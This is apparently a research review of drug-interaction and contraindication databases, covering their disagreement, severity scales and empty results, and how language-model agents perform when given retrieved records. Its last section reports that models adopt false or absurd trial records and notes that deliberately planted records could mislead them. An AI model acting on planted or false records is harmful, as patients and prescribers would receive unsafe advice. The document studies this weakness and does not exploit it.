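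To check whether the lists differed mainly on minor interactions, the team also compared them with a reference set of 360 critical interactions that an expert panel had chosen for US electronic health records. DrugBank contained 211 of them (59%) and NDF-RT contained 207 (58%). Of the 360, 146 were in both databases and 88 were in neither.

These counts are enough to work out kappa. The two sources gave the same answer, listed or not listed, for 234 of the 360 pairs, or 65%. By chance they would have done so for about 51%:

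κ = (0.650 − 0.513) / (1 − 0.513) ≈ 0.28

Agreement was only fair even on interactions that experts consider critical. Multum, a commercial database, contained 328 of the 360 interactions (91%). The panel had looked at how existing drug databases rated each interaction, which may have raised Multum's figure, but the gap is large.

Many of the missing pairs come from interactions that involve a whole class of drugs, and a curator who enters pairs one by one can easily miss some members of a class. The reference set pairs the cancer drug irinotecan with 23 other drugs, but DrugBank had only five of those pairs and NDF-RT had one. Both did better on tizanidine, each with six of the seven pairs in the group that includes ciprofloxacin. The 59% describes DrugBank's 2014 release and probably understates today's coverage. DrugBank's interaction count has grown more than a hundredfold since then,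 and its newer rules for whole categories should have filled many of these gaps.

The team also checked a year of prescriptions from the Washington, D.C. area against both lists. The prescriptions contained 35.5 million pairs of drugs that a patient had received together, or 45.2 million pairs after the team split combination products into their ingredients.

| Source of the alert | Alerts | Share of ingredient pairs |
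|---|---|---|
| NDF-RT | 808,285 | 1.8% |
| DrugBank | 1,170,693 | 2.6% |
| Both | 382,833 | 0.8% |
| Either | 1,596,145 | 3.5% |

The paper gives 808,285 both as the NDF-RT figure and as the number of distinct drug pairs in the data, so one of the two may be a copying error.

A single record can greatly change counts like these. Amlodipine with simvastatin was the most common interacting pair, with 76,980 prescriptions. It produced almost a tenth of NDF-RT's alerts and none of DrugBank's.

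### More recent checks on DrugBank

Another early comparison, *GraphSAW* (Shoshi, Hoppe and colleagues, 2015), gave a similar result. It combined DrugBank with ABDA, a commercial German database for pharmacists and doctors. Of 51,520 interactions, 6,148 (12%) were in both databases.

DrugBank then grew very quickly, and some researchers distrusted the additions. *City-wide Analysis of Electronic Health Records Reveals Gender and Age Biases* (2018), a study of prescriptions for interacting drugs, used a DrugBank list from 2011. Its researchers had checked interactions from the much larger version 5.0 against Drugs.com and couldn't confirm many of them.

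*A Comparative Analysis of Three Online Drug-Drug Interaction Checkers* (Aguilar, Cruz and colleagues, 2024) compared DrugBank's checker with two that clinicians use, Medscape's and Micromedex's. The sample was 797 dental patients in Brazil who were taking a psychotropic drug, such as an opioid or antidepressant, and at least one other medicine. DrugBank's checker found an interaction for 736 of them (92%), Medscape's for 473 (59%) and Micromedex's for 366 (46%). Agreement among the three checkers, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.165, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

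DrugBank missed only 14 of the 750 patients for whom at least one checker found an interaction. For 227 patients, it was the only checker to find one. This is good evidence that DrugBank now warns more often than the other two checkers, at least for these drugs. But the study counted any interaction, however minor, and nobody judged whether the extra warnings were correct.

A better audit would repeat the test with the 360 critical interactions on a current release, then have pharmacists review a random sample of the other records.

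### Comparisons of clinical databases

Commercial and national databases that doctors use every day don't agree much better. *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants* (Coumau, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) compares the interactions listed for six blood thinners in the three databases most used in Switzerland (Lexi-Interact, Pharmavista and MediQ). Together, the databases list 2,496 interactions, including those with foods, herbs, tobacco and alcohol. Only 330 (13.2%) were in all three databases, 571 were in two, and 1,594 (63.8%) were in one. (These counts add up to 2,495, one fewer than the paper's stated total.) Lexi-Interact listed 1,912, more than twice as many as MediQ.

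Hecker and colleagues entered the medicines of 627 people with multiple sclerosis at two German hospitals into Stockley's, Drugs.com and MediQ. Together the databases listed 1,684 different interactions among those medicines, 318 of which appeared in all three.

*Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* (Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues, 2022) compared the full lists in the British National Formulary (BNF), the French Thesaurus and Micromedex. About 78% of the 121,351 interactions were in only one of the three. This is partly because Micromedex covers 1,967 ingredients and the BNF 984, so many pairs in Micromedex include a drug that isn't in the BNF list.

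Agreement was higher in *Comparison of potential drug-drug interactions with metabolic syndrome medications* (2019), which checked 84 common drugs for conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. Micromedex listed 724 of the 1,285 interactions found and Drugs.com listed 1,122, so 561 must have been in both.

Databases agree much less on herbal medicines. Phan, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Herbal medicine use disclosure, database-flagged potential herb-drug interactions*, interviewed 658 patients with long-term illnesses at two hospitals in Vietnam and checked the herbs they used in four databases. They found 120 interacting pairs, of which 105 were a herb and a drug and 15 were two herbs. Two pairs were in all four databases, and 104 were in only one.

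| Databases | Interactions in any | In every one | In only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrugBank, NDF-RT | 18,143 | 15% | 85% |
| DrugBank, ABDA | 51,520 | 12% | 88% |
| Lexi-Interact, Pharmavista, MediQ | 2,496 | 13% | 64% |
| Stockley's, Drugs.com, MediQ | 1,684 | 19% | 53% |
| Micromedex, Drugs.com | 1,285 | 44% | 56% |
| Four databases with herbs | 120 | 2% | 87% |

The rows in the table can't be read as a ranking, because agreement depends partly on how many databases and which drugs a study covers. Adding a fourth database can lower the share of interactions found in all of them but not raise it, and a study of common drugs will find more agreement than one that includes obscure drugs.

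The Vietnamese figures also conflict with each other. The four databases' counts (51, 33, 24 and 12) add up to 120, which is possible only if no pair was in more than one database. The finding that herb databases rarely agree is probably reliable, but the exact percentages may not be.

Phan and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of −0.065 and conclude that the databases agreed less often than they would by chance. This figure overstates the disagreement because the study's 120 pairs were each listed by at least one database, which excludes every pair that all four databases agree isn't an interaction.

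The choice of drug pairs can change kappa substantially, so values from studies that selected their pairs differently can't be compared directly. In an invented example, two databases each list 60 interactions and share 20, so 100 pairs are in at least one. On those 100 pairs, the databases agree 20% of the time, chance agreement is 52%, and kappa is −0.67. Adding 900 pairs that neither database lists raises agreement to 92%, chance agreement to about 89%, and kappa to 0.29.

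### Severity ratings

Databases that list the same interaction may rate its severity differently. In the multiple sclerosis study, Stockley's rated 264 of its 706 interactions severe (37%), Drugs.com 133 of 923 (14%) and MediQ 10 of 1,161 (0.9%). Stockley's gave its highest rating to 110 interactions that MediQ rated mild. All three databases gave a severe rating to only six of the 336 interactions that at least one of them rated severe. All six involved the antidepressant citalopram.

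The choice of database could determine whether a doctor gets a serious warning about a patient. Of the 627 patients, 221 (35%) had a severe interaction according to at least one database, but only 11 did according to MediQ by itself.

Studies from 2026 found equally wide gaps. *Potential drug-drug interaction risks of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors in outpatients* screened 3,476 prescriptions for a common group of antidepressants (SSRIs). Micromedex rated 98.8% of the interactions it found as major, and Lexi-Interact 9.2%. Some of this difference could come from which interactions each database lists. In *A comparison of five different drug-drug interaction checkers* (2025), Micromedex had the fewest interactions for SSRIs and Drugs.com the most, and a list that leaves out minor interactions will have a higher share of major ones. Coverage can't be the whole explanation, because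 the 2026 study also compared ratings for 32 drug pairs that both databases listed, and only five matched (kappa = 0.034).

Databases can differ less in their advice about an interaction than in how they rate it. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* compared three databases on 107 interactions.

| | Micromedex | Lexicomp | Drugs.com |
|---|---|---|---|
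| Rated major | 60.7% | 15.9% | 22.4% |
| Advice to avoid or substitute | 23.4% | 15.0% | 13.1% |
| Advice to monitor only | 37.4% | 69.2% | 66.4% |

Micromedex rated almost four times as many interactions "major" as Lexicomp did, but advised avoiding the combination only about one and a half times as often. Because "major" in one database may call for the same action as "moderate" in another, an agent should retrieve the advice as well as the rating.

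Some published figures overstate disagreement about severity because they count an interaction missing from one database as a difference in severity. In the metabolic syndrome study, the severity ratings matched for 481 of 1,285 drug pairs, or 37%. But only 561 pairs were in both databases, and the ratings matched for 86% of those. For these common drugs, most of the disagreement came from missing entries.

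### Why the sources differ

There is no standard definition of a drug–drug interaction, so each database has its own rules for what to include. Some apply an interaction to every drug in a class, while others list only the individual drugs for which there is evidence. Databases also differ because they serve different purposes. *Drug dosage modifications in 24 million in-patient prescriptions covering eight years*, a Danish study, pooled 15 sources into 2,558,568 interactions and found little overlap between the sources. Some covered only HIV or cancer drugs, and some were collections of text for training language software. The study classed DrugBank as a bioinformatics and drug-safety resource, separate from the sources meant for clinical use.

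Databases also require different amounts of evidence. Hecker and colleagues note that a single case report may be enough for one database, while another relies on knowing which enzymes break the drugs down. The second approach produces theoretical interactions, which are expected from how the drugs work but may never have been seen in a patient. Citalopram, an SSRI antidepressant, and fingolimod, a multiple sclerosis drug, can each affect the heart's rhythm, and both Stockley's and Drugs.com rate the combination severe. But in clinical studies, abnormal ECGs were no more common in patients taking fingolimod with an SSRI than in those taking fingolimod alone.

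When the evidence is unclear, database editors must decide how cautious to be. Pharmavista tends to rate an interaction as severe if its mechanism is uncertain, whereas Lexi-Interact reserves its top rating for life-threatening interactions. The databases also differ on how strongly some drugs block the enzymes that clear others. Taking the heart drug dronedarone with a blood thinner is rated high-risk in Pharmavista, moderate in Lexi-Interact and low-risk in MediQ.

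The databases use different severity scales. MediQ has four levels, Lexi-Interact five and Pharmavista six, so Coumau and colleagues had to merge them into high, moderate and low, which they acknowledge may have created some mismatches. After merging, agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.398 for high-risk interactions but only about 0.05 for moderate and low ones. The databases were more consistent about how an interaction works. Coumau and colleagues found only 16 conflicts over the mechanism among the interactions that at least two databases listed.

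Databases update at different times. *Potentially Clinically Relevant Drug–Drug Interactions in Oncology Patients Receiving Chronic Opioid Therapy* (2026) notes that Lexicomp and Medscape change continuously and have no version numbers, so its results hold only for July 11 to 16, 2026, the dates of its searches. An agent that queries such a source should record the date with the answer, because nobody can look up the old version later.

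### Disagreement and error

If one database lists an interaction and another doesn't, at least one of them may be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. In the Washington prescriptions, NDF-RT listed an interaction between amlodipine and simvastatin, and DrugBank didn't. Amlodipine does raise the level of simvastatin in the blood, and the US label limits the simvastatin dose for patients who take both. DrugBank listed an interaction between the antibiotic amoxicillin and ethinyl estradiol, a hormone in contraceptive pills, and NDF-RT didn't. Doctors used to worry that amoxicillin made the pill less reliable, but contraceptive guidelines no longer restrict the combination.

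An overlap figure doesn't distinguish real interactions from false ones when only one source lists them. Telling them apart requires checking the evidence, which most of the comparisons above didn't do, so a 13% overlap doesn't mean that 87% of the interactions are false.

Agreement between databases can also mislead, because some share suppliers. According to *Potential drug-drug interactions of antiretrovirals and antimicrobials detected by three databases* (2021), Drugs.com gets its information from four organisations, including Multum, Micromedex and Lexicomp. A match between Micromedex and Drugs.com may therefore reflect copied data, like a match between DrugCentral and PrimeKG. Databases that share a supplier can still disagree, as the severity ratings above show.

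### How a combination rule sets the number of warnings

An agent with access to several databases needs a rule for combining them. It could warn the doctor if any database lists an interaction, or only if two or more agree. The Swiss counts show how much that choice affects the number of warnings. The last column gives the number of interactions that at least that many databases rated high-risk.

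| Databases that must agree | Interactions | Rated high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 2,496 | 275 |
| At least two | 901 | 79 |
| All three | 330 | 12 |

Every row uses the same data and the same six blood thinners. Changing "any" to "all" in one line of code removes 87% of the interactions and 96% of the high-risk ratings.

Suppose that each of three databases contains 60% of true interactions, about the share of the critical set found in DrugBank and in NDF-RT, and wrongly lists 5% of harmless drug pairs. If their errors were independent, flagging every pair listed in at least one database would catch 94% of true interactions and wrongly flag 14% of harmless pairs. Flagging only pairs listed in at least two would catch 65% and wrongly flag 0.7%. Flagging only pairs listed in all three would catch 22%, with almost no false warnings.

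Drug-interaction databases tend to miss the same interactions, so adding sources helps less than it would if their gaps were independent. DrugBank and NDF-RT together covered 76% of the 360 critical interactions, compared with the roughly 82% expected from independent gaps.

Hecker and colleagues recommend checking more than one database to avoid missing interactions, which in practice means using the "any" rule. That makes sense for a pharmacist who can dismiss weak warnings, but less clearly for an agent that passes every warning on to a busy doctor. One compromise is to accept a single source when it says to avoid the combination, and to require a second source for all other warnings.

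### What an empty result means

A search that returns no interaction supports the conclusion that two drugs are safe together only if someone has reviewed the combination and found no problem. A search can return nothing for several other reasons, and an empty result is easy to mistake for evidence of safety.

A database may lack an interaction that others list. *Identification of Drug Interaction Adverse Events in Patients With COVID-19* compared how five interaction checkers rated the heart drug amiodarone taken with hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that some doctors gave to COVID-19 patients. Lexicomp had no interaction for the pair. Of the other four, one rated the interaction major, two rated it serious, and one listed the drugs as not to be given together.

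A database may lack one of the drugs. *Concomitant Administration of Psychotropic and Prostate Cancer Drugs* (2024) found that Drugs.com lacked 43 of the psychotropic drugs it checked, including tiapride, which doctors use in alcohol withdrawal. In the Vietnamese study, 135 of the 320 patients who used herbs took at least one plant that none of the four databases contained. Phan and colleagues left these patients out of their interaction counts, which is better than recording them as having no interactions. But 96% of the herb users hadn't told their doctors about the herbs, so an agent working from the medical record wouldn't have searched for them.

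Editors can also leave out a combination because they think no doctor would prescribe it. Patients shouldn't take two direct oral anticoagulants together, since both prevent clotting and together they raise the risk of bleeding. MediQ lists such pairs, but Pharmavista's editors omitted them as clinically implausible. A patient could still end up on both if one doctor doesn't know what another has prescribed. An agent that checked only Pharmavista would get no result for the pair, although this is one of the more dangerous prescribing errors it could catch.

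MediQ separates pairs with no known interaction from pairs that its staff haven't assessed. Hecker and colleagues treated the two as equivalent for simplicity, and Coumau and colleagues put unassessed pairs in the low-risk group. A developer who converts several databases to one format could easily lose this distinction too. Aguilar and colleagues were more careful and gave a separate code to patients whose drugs included any of the 12 missing from Medscape.

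*Unveiling Drug-Drug Interactions in Dental Patients* (Colibășanu, Ardelean and colleagues, 2025) used DrugBank's interaction checker on 1,332 drug pairs from 105 patients in Romania, and the checker returned "No interactions found" for 790 of the pairs. The checker comes with a warning that this message doesn't definitively mean there is no interaction. If an agent's tool returns only an empty list, the model never receives that warning. The tool should at least report whether it found both drugs, which source it searched, and on what date.

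### Excessive warnings

Developers who respond to these gaps by showing every warning from every source also do harm. Coumau and colleagues describe how large numbers of minor alerts make prescribers less vigilant, so they can miss the few that matter. A doctor who takes every alert seriously may stop a drug that the patient needs, or replace it with a worse one.

A patient on n drugs has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to check, which is 15 pairs for six drugs and 45 for ten. In the Romanian study, DrugBank's checker found an interaction for 41% of pairs, but a major one for only 2.3%. At those rates, patients on six drugs would have about six warnings each on average, with about one major warning for every three patients. The rates come from a single dental clinic, where many of the drugs were anaesthetics and painkillers, so they may be higher or lower for other patients.

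The Washington data show the same imbalance, even with the much smaller 2014 version of DrugBank. Patients received one of the 360 critical combinations 26,672 times, while DrugBank produced 1,170,693 alerts, or about 44 for each time a patient received a critical combination. Many of the other alerts may have been useful, since the critical list was deliberately short, but few doctors would read 44 alerts carefully to find the critical one.

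If an agent shows only severe interactions, the result depends on whose ratings it uses. Stockley's gives its highest rating to paracetamol with ibuprofen, two painkillers that doctors often recommend together, while MediQ rates the pair mild. One woman in the multiple sclerosis study took four drugs, and Stockley's rated all six possible pairs severe, so an agent that ruled out every severe pair would leave her with one drug.

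None of this measures how many patients are harmed. Hecker and colleagues didn't record whether their patients had adverse reactions, or whether the doctors knew about the interactions and had accepted the risk. A doctor may knowingly prescribe an interacting pair and monitor the patient with blood tests or ECGs. An agent that has only the list of drugs can't tell whether the doctor accepted the risk or missed the interaction.

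## Which sources record contraindications

Interaction checkers cover the other drugs a patient takes, but a disease can also make a drug dangerous. Hetionet has no contraindication edges, so an agent mainly depends on drug labels and on DrugCentral, which it can query directly or through PrimeKG.

### The contraindications in PrimeKG

*Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine* (Chandak, Huang and Zitnik, 2023) describes PrimeKG, which has 129,375 nodes and about 4 million edges. It covers 17,080 diseases, compared with Hetionet's 137. Its drug–disease edges come from a copy of DrugCentral downloaded in June 2021. They record indications, contraindications and 2,568 off-label uses, which doctors have adopted without a regulator's approval. The paper's description of the DrugCentral data lists 26,698 indications and 8,642 contraindications, but these figures are almost certainly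 swapped, since the graph itself has about three times as many contraindications as indications.

DrugCentral took most of these contraindications from OMOP, a research project that created a common format for health data. According to *Exploring DrugCentral* (Halip, Avram and colleagues, 2023), the facts up to 2012 came from OMOP. OMOP's successor then restricted access, so DrugCentral's curators took later facts from drug labels by hand. The original OMOP extract had 27,851 contraindications, according to *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* (Blankart and Lichtenberg, 2025). DrugCentral's 2022 release had 27,671 in total, so nearly all of them probably date from that extract.

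OMOP may have got its contraindications from First Databank, a company that sells drug information to hospitals and pharmacies. HL7, a standards organisation for health data, lists "First Data Bank Indications and Contraindications" among the OMOP vocabularies that require a licence. The licence would explain the restricted access, but it doesn't prove where DrugCentral's records came from. If they did come from First Databank, most of PrimeKG's contraindications are a company's editorial judgments from 2012 or earlier. An agent can't check this from PrimeKG, because the graph's edges don't record a source document.

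### How often text mentions a contraindication

Rayeed and colleagues used PrimeKG as the reference for measuring how much of this information appears in ordinary text. For each of the 595 drugs with at least three indications and three contraindications in the graph, they picked three of each at random. Wikipedia had a long enough article on 574 of these drugs, which gave 1,722 indications and as many contraindications. They also collected about 40 PubMed abstracts and up to five labels per drug.

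A program searched each text for the disease's name or a synonym. Broader terms didn't count, so "diabetes" wasn't a match for type 1 diabetes. The program also searched for unrelated diseases, to see how often a name appears by coincidence. Their names appeared about 1% of the time in Wikipedia and 2% to 3% in labels.

| Text searched | Indications found | Contraindications found | Within-drug odds ratio |
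|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.3% | 9.8% | 2.43 |
| PubMed abstracts | 26.3% | 11.4% | 2.77 |
| Wikipedia and PubMed | 29.0% | 15.9% | 2.19 |
| Whole label | 23.7% | 22.9% | 1.05 |
| Label's section for that type of fact | 19.1% | 2.6% | 9.85 |

The label rows cover only the 472 drugs with labels. Half of the PubMed search was for papers on side effects and contraindications, but the search found only 1.2 points more contraindications than a general one. Papers on a drug's toxicity seldom name the diseases that rule out its use.

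The odds ratio compares each drug with itself. Famous drugs have long articles, so comparing one drug's uses with another's contraindications could end up measuring fame. Suppose an article mentions two of a drug's three indications and one of its three contraindications. The odds are 2 to 1 for indications and 1 to 2 for contraindications, so the odds ratio is 4. Rayeed and colleagues combined the drugs with the Mantel–Haenszel formula:

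odds ratio = Σ (a × d / n) / Σ (b × c / n)

For each drug, a and b are the numbers of indications that the text mentions and omits, c and d are the same counts for contraindications, and n is the total, here 6. A result of 1 means the text favors neither indications nor contraindications.

Part of the gap arises because PrimeKG's lists of contraindications are longer, and a short article will leave out more of a long list. Rayeed and colleagues also fitted a model that holds list length fixed. Its coefficient for Wikipedia and PubMed together implies an odds ratio of about 1.4, down from 2.19. The remaining bias is still unlikely to be due to chance, but it is much smaller than the "about twice" reported in the paper's abstract.

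To check whether the program was creating the gap, Rayeed and colleagues ran it on Hetionet's *treats* and *palliates* edges, which both describe benefits. Overall, Wikipedia mentioned 57.3% of the *treats* edges and 56.1% of the *palliates* edges. But for the 51 drugs that had both kinds, the within-drug odds ratio was 2.48, about as large as the one for contraindications. The 95% interval was wide (1.21 to 5.08), and the difference was no longer significant with list length held fixed. Rayeed and colleagues count this as finding no gap, but with so few drugs the result is closer to inconclusive. The labels are a better check, because the same program found indications and contraindications there about equally often.

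### Where labels put safety facts

An agent that reads only a label's Contraindications section will miss nearly all the contraindications in PrimeKG. The program found 2.6% of them in that section and 22.9% in the whole label. Four people then checked the section for 50 of the facts that the program hadn't found there. They reached a majority verdict on 49 and confirmed that 45 were absent. Most of the facts that the label does contain are in the boxed warning, Warnings and Precautions, Adverse Reactions, and Use in Specific Populations.

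The whole label also contained 11.4% of the contraindications missing from both Wikipedia and PubMed, but only 5.1% of the indications missing from both.

Some of these matches are doubtful because the Adverse Reactions section lists what a drug may cause, not which patients should avoid it. Rayeed and colleagues counted a matched sentence as support for a contraindication if it said that the drug may cause or worsen the disease. For example, they accepted "Hematological: agranulocytosis, thrombocytopenia", which comes from a list of side effects. A drug that can cause a blood disorder is often a poor choice for someone who already has it, but the list doesn't include that warning. If only outright prohibitions are counted, the whole label supports 2.2% of the graph's contraindications.

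### What models remember and what they can read

In the five-option test described earlier, larger Qwen2.5 models did better than smaller ones on indications but hardly better on contraindications. Rayeed and colleagues also wrote a harder test, in which most of the wrong options were closely related diseases and the model could answer that it didn't have enough information. On this test, three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each from a different developer, scored 56% to 59% on indications and 13% to 33% on contraindications. OLMo-2 mostly chose the wrong disease, while Granite-3.1 declined to answer two-thirds of the contraindication questions.

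The researchers then added a passage about the drug from Wikipedia and PubMed. When the passage mentioned the right disease, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on contraindications and 11.1 points on indications. They conclude that models use facts about safety just as well as facts about benefits. The gains are similar, but accuracy on contraindications and indications differs widely.

| Average of the three models | No passage | Passage mentions the disease |
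|---|---|---|
| Indications | 76.9% | 88.0% |
| Contraindications | 31.3% | 45.6% |

The passage removed almost half of the failures on indications but only about a fifth of those on contraindications. This may be partly because the questions asked in which disease the drug "must" not be given, while most of the text contained only warnings. The models declined to answer 41.6% of the contraindication questions, which is arguably correct when the passage gives a warning rather than a prohibition.

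These models all date from 2024. *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer one, Qwen3.5-35B, on yes-or-no questions drawn from PrimeKG, where guessing scores 50%. The newer model still had the gap, scoring 92.5% on indications and 53.7% on contraindications from memory. When the prompt included the graph's complete list of contraindications for the drug, the model scored 95.8%. With an unrelated list of the same length, it scored 52.5%. The questions and the lists came from the same graph, so the 95.8% measures how well the model reads a supplied list, not how medically accurate its answers are. Qwen3.5-35B is a mid-sized open model, and neither study tested the strongest commercial models.

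Limiting each lookup to 12 edges cut accuracy on three of the question types from 91.3% to 71.8%, apparently because the model took any fact missing from the results to be false. Warning the model that the results might be incomplete helped with only one of the three types.

### Sending safety questions to the label

Rayeed and colleagues recommend that agents look up benefits in general text and dangers in labels or structured databases. They tested the label half of this advice by giving the three models label excerpts in place of the Wikipedia and PubMed passages. The abstract reports a gain of 15.8 points "whenever the label states the fact", which was the case for 135 of the 346 contraindication questions. On the other 211, accuracy fell by 4.9 points. The overall gain is therefore

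(135 × 15.8 − 211 × 4.9) / 346 ≈ 3.2 points

with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 6.6, so there may be no gain at all.

The 3.2-point gain may be too high an estimate for contraindications in general. The label contained the answer to 39% of the test questions, but only 22.9% of the randomly chosen contraindications. At that lower rate, the gains and losses would roughly cancel out (0.229 × 15.8 − 0.771 × 4.9 ≈ −0.2). The excerpts were also better than an agent could expect to find, because software had cut them around each mention of the correct disease or its broader group, and an agent doesn't know the correct disease in advance.

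Other features of the test make labels look worse than they are. The excerpts were at most 1,800 characters long, but a current model can read much more of a label. Some of the lost accuracy was also harmless, because the models declined to answer more often when the label didn't contain the answer. Labels are probably still the right place to check for a danger, but this experiment is weak evidence for that.

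For benefits, the label excerpts clearly did worse. They lowered accuracy on indications by 6.6 points, so an agent shouldn't use labels for everything.

The experiment didn't include a database lookup. DrugCentral would have scored close to 100%, because the answer key came from it.

### Whether the graph is right

All of these results depend on PrimeKG being correct, yet the program found fewer than a quarter of PrimeKG's contraindications in the labels. The program may have missed facts that the labels word differently, or PrimeKG's diseases may be too specific. PrimeKG may also list mild cautions as contraindications, or contain true facts that the labels lack.

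The program probably missed much of what the labels contain. A label has to list the drug's approved uses, but the program found only 23.7% of PrimeKG's indications there. Errors in the graph are unlikely to explain so large a shortfall. *InContext*, which compiled its own reference set of indications, found no support for at least a third of DrugCentral's, a high share but well below the roughly three-quarters that the program failed to find. A low match rate for contraindications is therefore weak evidence that the graph is wrong.

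Rayeed and colleagues attribute the low match rate to PrimeKG's narrow disease subtypes. Some of this detail may come from MONDO, the disease vocabulary that PrimeKG uses. Chandak and colleagues note that MONDO has 37 subtypes of autism, although researchers have identified only three clinically. But the Wikipedia results suggest that subtypes matter less for contraindications than for indications. After correcting for coincidences, accepting broader disease names added 14.1 points for indications and only 1.7 for contraindications. Broader names could make more difference in labels, which mention many more conditions.

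There is better evidence that the graph overstates cautions. Blankart and Lichtenberg applied DrugCentral's list to 1.6 million prescriptions that 46,770 Americans received between 2016 and 2021. By that list, 54% of the prescriptions were contraindicated by a condition the patient had. The rate was higher for approved uses (56.2%) than for off-label ones (48.8%). A list that rules out more than half of what doctors prescribe is probably too broad, although Blankart and Lichtenberg attribute the result to widespread poor prescribing, which may explain some of it. The study also grouped diseases by the first three characters of their diagnosis codes, which could create false matches between related conditions.

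Du and colleagues compared PrimeKG with prescribing in 183,950 hospital admissions. On average, having a disease that the graph lists as an indication roughly tripled a patient's odds of receiving the drug. For diseases listed as contraindications, the odds were about 1.13 times those of other patients, when they should have been lower. The figure for drugs and diseases with no recorded relation was similar, at 1.08. Doctors consistently avoided the drug for 649 of the contraindications, but for 1,817 they consistently prescribed it more often to patients with the disease than to other patients. One of the 1,817 is clearly an error. PrimeKG lists the blood thinner fondaparinux as contraindicated in heparin-induced thrombocytopenia, a dangerous clotting reaction to another blood thinner, although fondaparinux is a standard treatment for it.

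Prescribing rates can't settle most of the other cases, because very sick patients receive more drugs of every kind. For example, PrimeKG lists the antibiotic vancomycin as contraindicated in kidney disease, which is too strong. Vancomycin can damage the kidneys, but doctors still give it to these patients for serious infections, with an adjusted dose and blood tests.

Du and colleagues use vancomycin in a test question about a patient with failing kidneys, and the answer scored as correct is that the drug is contraindicated. Many doctors would disagree, but a model that did so would be marked wrong. Some of the models' low scores on contraindications may therefore come from errors in the answer key.

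Pharmacists could find out which explanation is most common by taking 300 random contraindications that the program didn't find and reading each drug's whole label. If the label states the contraindication in other words, the program missed it. If the label names only a broader disease, the graph is too specific. If the label lists only a side effect or a mild caution, the graph overstates the danger. If the label has none of these, the pharmacists would need to check foreign labels, treatment guidelines and trials to find out whether the contraindication is true. With 300 contraindications, an estimated share of 30% would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

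DrugCentral could also publish which contraindications came from OMOP and which from labels. If the program found the label-based ones much more often, the OMOP data would be the likely source of the problem.

### A system built on Korean safety data

*Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model System for Comprehensive Drug Contraindications* (Bang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) uses data from South Korea's Drug Utilization Review, a national programme that warns about unsafe prescriptions. The data list drugs that patients shouldn't take at certain ages, during pregnancy or with certain other drugs. The system doesn't cover diseases, so it couldn't answer the question about ciprofloxacin and myasthenia gravis.

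This system turns each database row into a short text and searches the texts by meaning and by keyword. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then answers from the results. Rayeed and colleagues cite it as a system that queries structured databases, but it doesn't look up records by drug identifier.

The test had 100 questions of each type, and the drug or pair was contraindicated in half of them.

| Question type | Accuracy without the data | Accuracy with the data | Contraindications missed, out of 50 |
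|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 52% | 94% | 5 |
| Children | 50% | 92% | 6 |
| Two drugs together | 51% | 79% | 21 |

The paper's abstract gives different results with the data (87% for pregnancy, 94% for age and 89% for drug pairs), but the counts of right and wrong answers match the table.

Judging by its scores, GPT-4o mini called nearly every drug contraindicated when it didn't have the data. That catches every danger, but a doctor would soon ignore the warnings. With the data, it called 21 of the 50 contraindicated drug pairs safe, and most of its mistakes were of this more dangerous kind.

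The system made these 21 mistakes because its search missed the right rows. The rows were in the database, since Bang and colleagues had taken the contraindicated pairs from it. The database contains only contraindications, so the system treats drugs as safe when the search finds nothing. A program that matched both drug names to their identifiers and looked up the exact pair should have found all 21.

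## How a wrong or missing record changes a recommendation

When a lookup returns a bad record, the model can use it, ignore it, combine it with what it learned in training, or abstain. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a proposed set of rules for business agents, requires an agent that abstains to name the missing evidence.

A model that accepts everything it retrieves will repeat any errors in those records, but the lookup is useless if the model always relies on what it learned in training instead. In most of the experiments below, models strongly tended to accept whatever was in the prompt.

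### False records

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, took 203 questions that compare two treatments, each with the clinical trials needed to answer it. They then replaced the name of one treatment throughout the question and the trials with an invented word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object, or a poisonous or illegal substance. For example, a model might read a trial reporting good results from heroin or a SIM card. Nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to answer "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain".

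Without the trials in the prompt, the models sometimes treated the false treatments as implausible. When the trials were included, the models answered much as they had for the real treatments, and they were little more cautious about a poison than about an invented word. Even when instructed to be sceptical, they chose "uncertain" at most 13 percentage points more often for the false treatments than for the real ones. Some responses rationalised the false treatments, including one that suggested "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material.

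Mo and colleagues tried two remedies on two small models. The first remedy used another model to flag implausible evidence. The second had the model answer from memory, then gave it that answer alongside the trials. Both remedies made the models slightly more uncertain, but the models still tended to follow the trials.

Some of this behaviour is reasonable. The questions asked what the supplied studies had found, and a person could summarise a trial of an absurd treatment without believing it. An invented word also looks just like the name of a new drug. A model trained before Xolremdi existed would not recognise the name, but it should still use the drug's label. Worryingly, the models barely distinguished unfamiliar treatments from ones that clearly should have been rejected. A false record about a real drug is far less absurd than a SIM card as a treatment, so a model is even less likely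 to reject it.

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) shows how one false drug fact can spoil otherwise sensible advice. The tested model repeatedly misidentified Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate. In three cases it implied that Monomil XL contained the anticlotting drug clopidogrel, was a calcium channel blocker, or was an opioid. Errors like these led to false safety concerns and unsafe recommendations. They came from the model rather than a database, but a wrong ingredient in a retrieved record could cause the same problems, because every interaction check depends on the ingredient.

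Better records would have prevented only a minority of that system's failures. Factual errors accounted for 14% of them, and most of the rest involved reasoning.

Because models tend to adopt the records they retrieve, they are also vulnerable to deliberate changes to a source. A model cannot distinguish a planted record from an accidental error, so protection depends largely on who can change the data and whether anyone reviews the changes.

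### Errors in a graph built from guidelines

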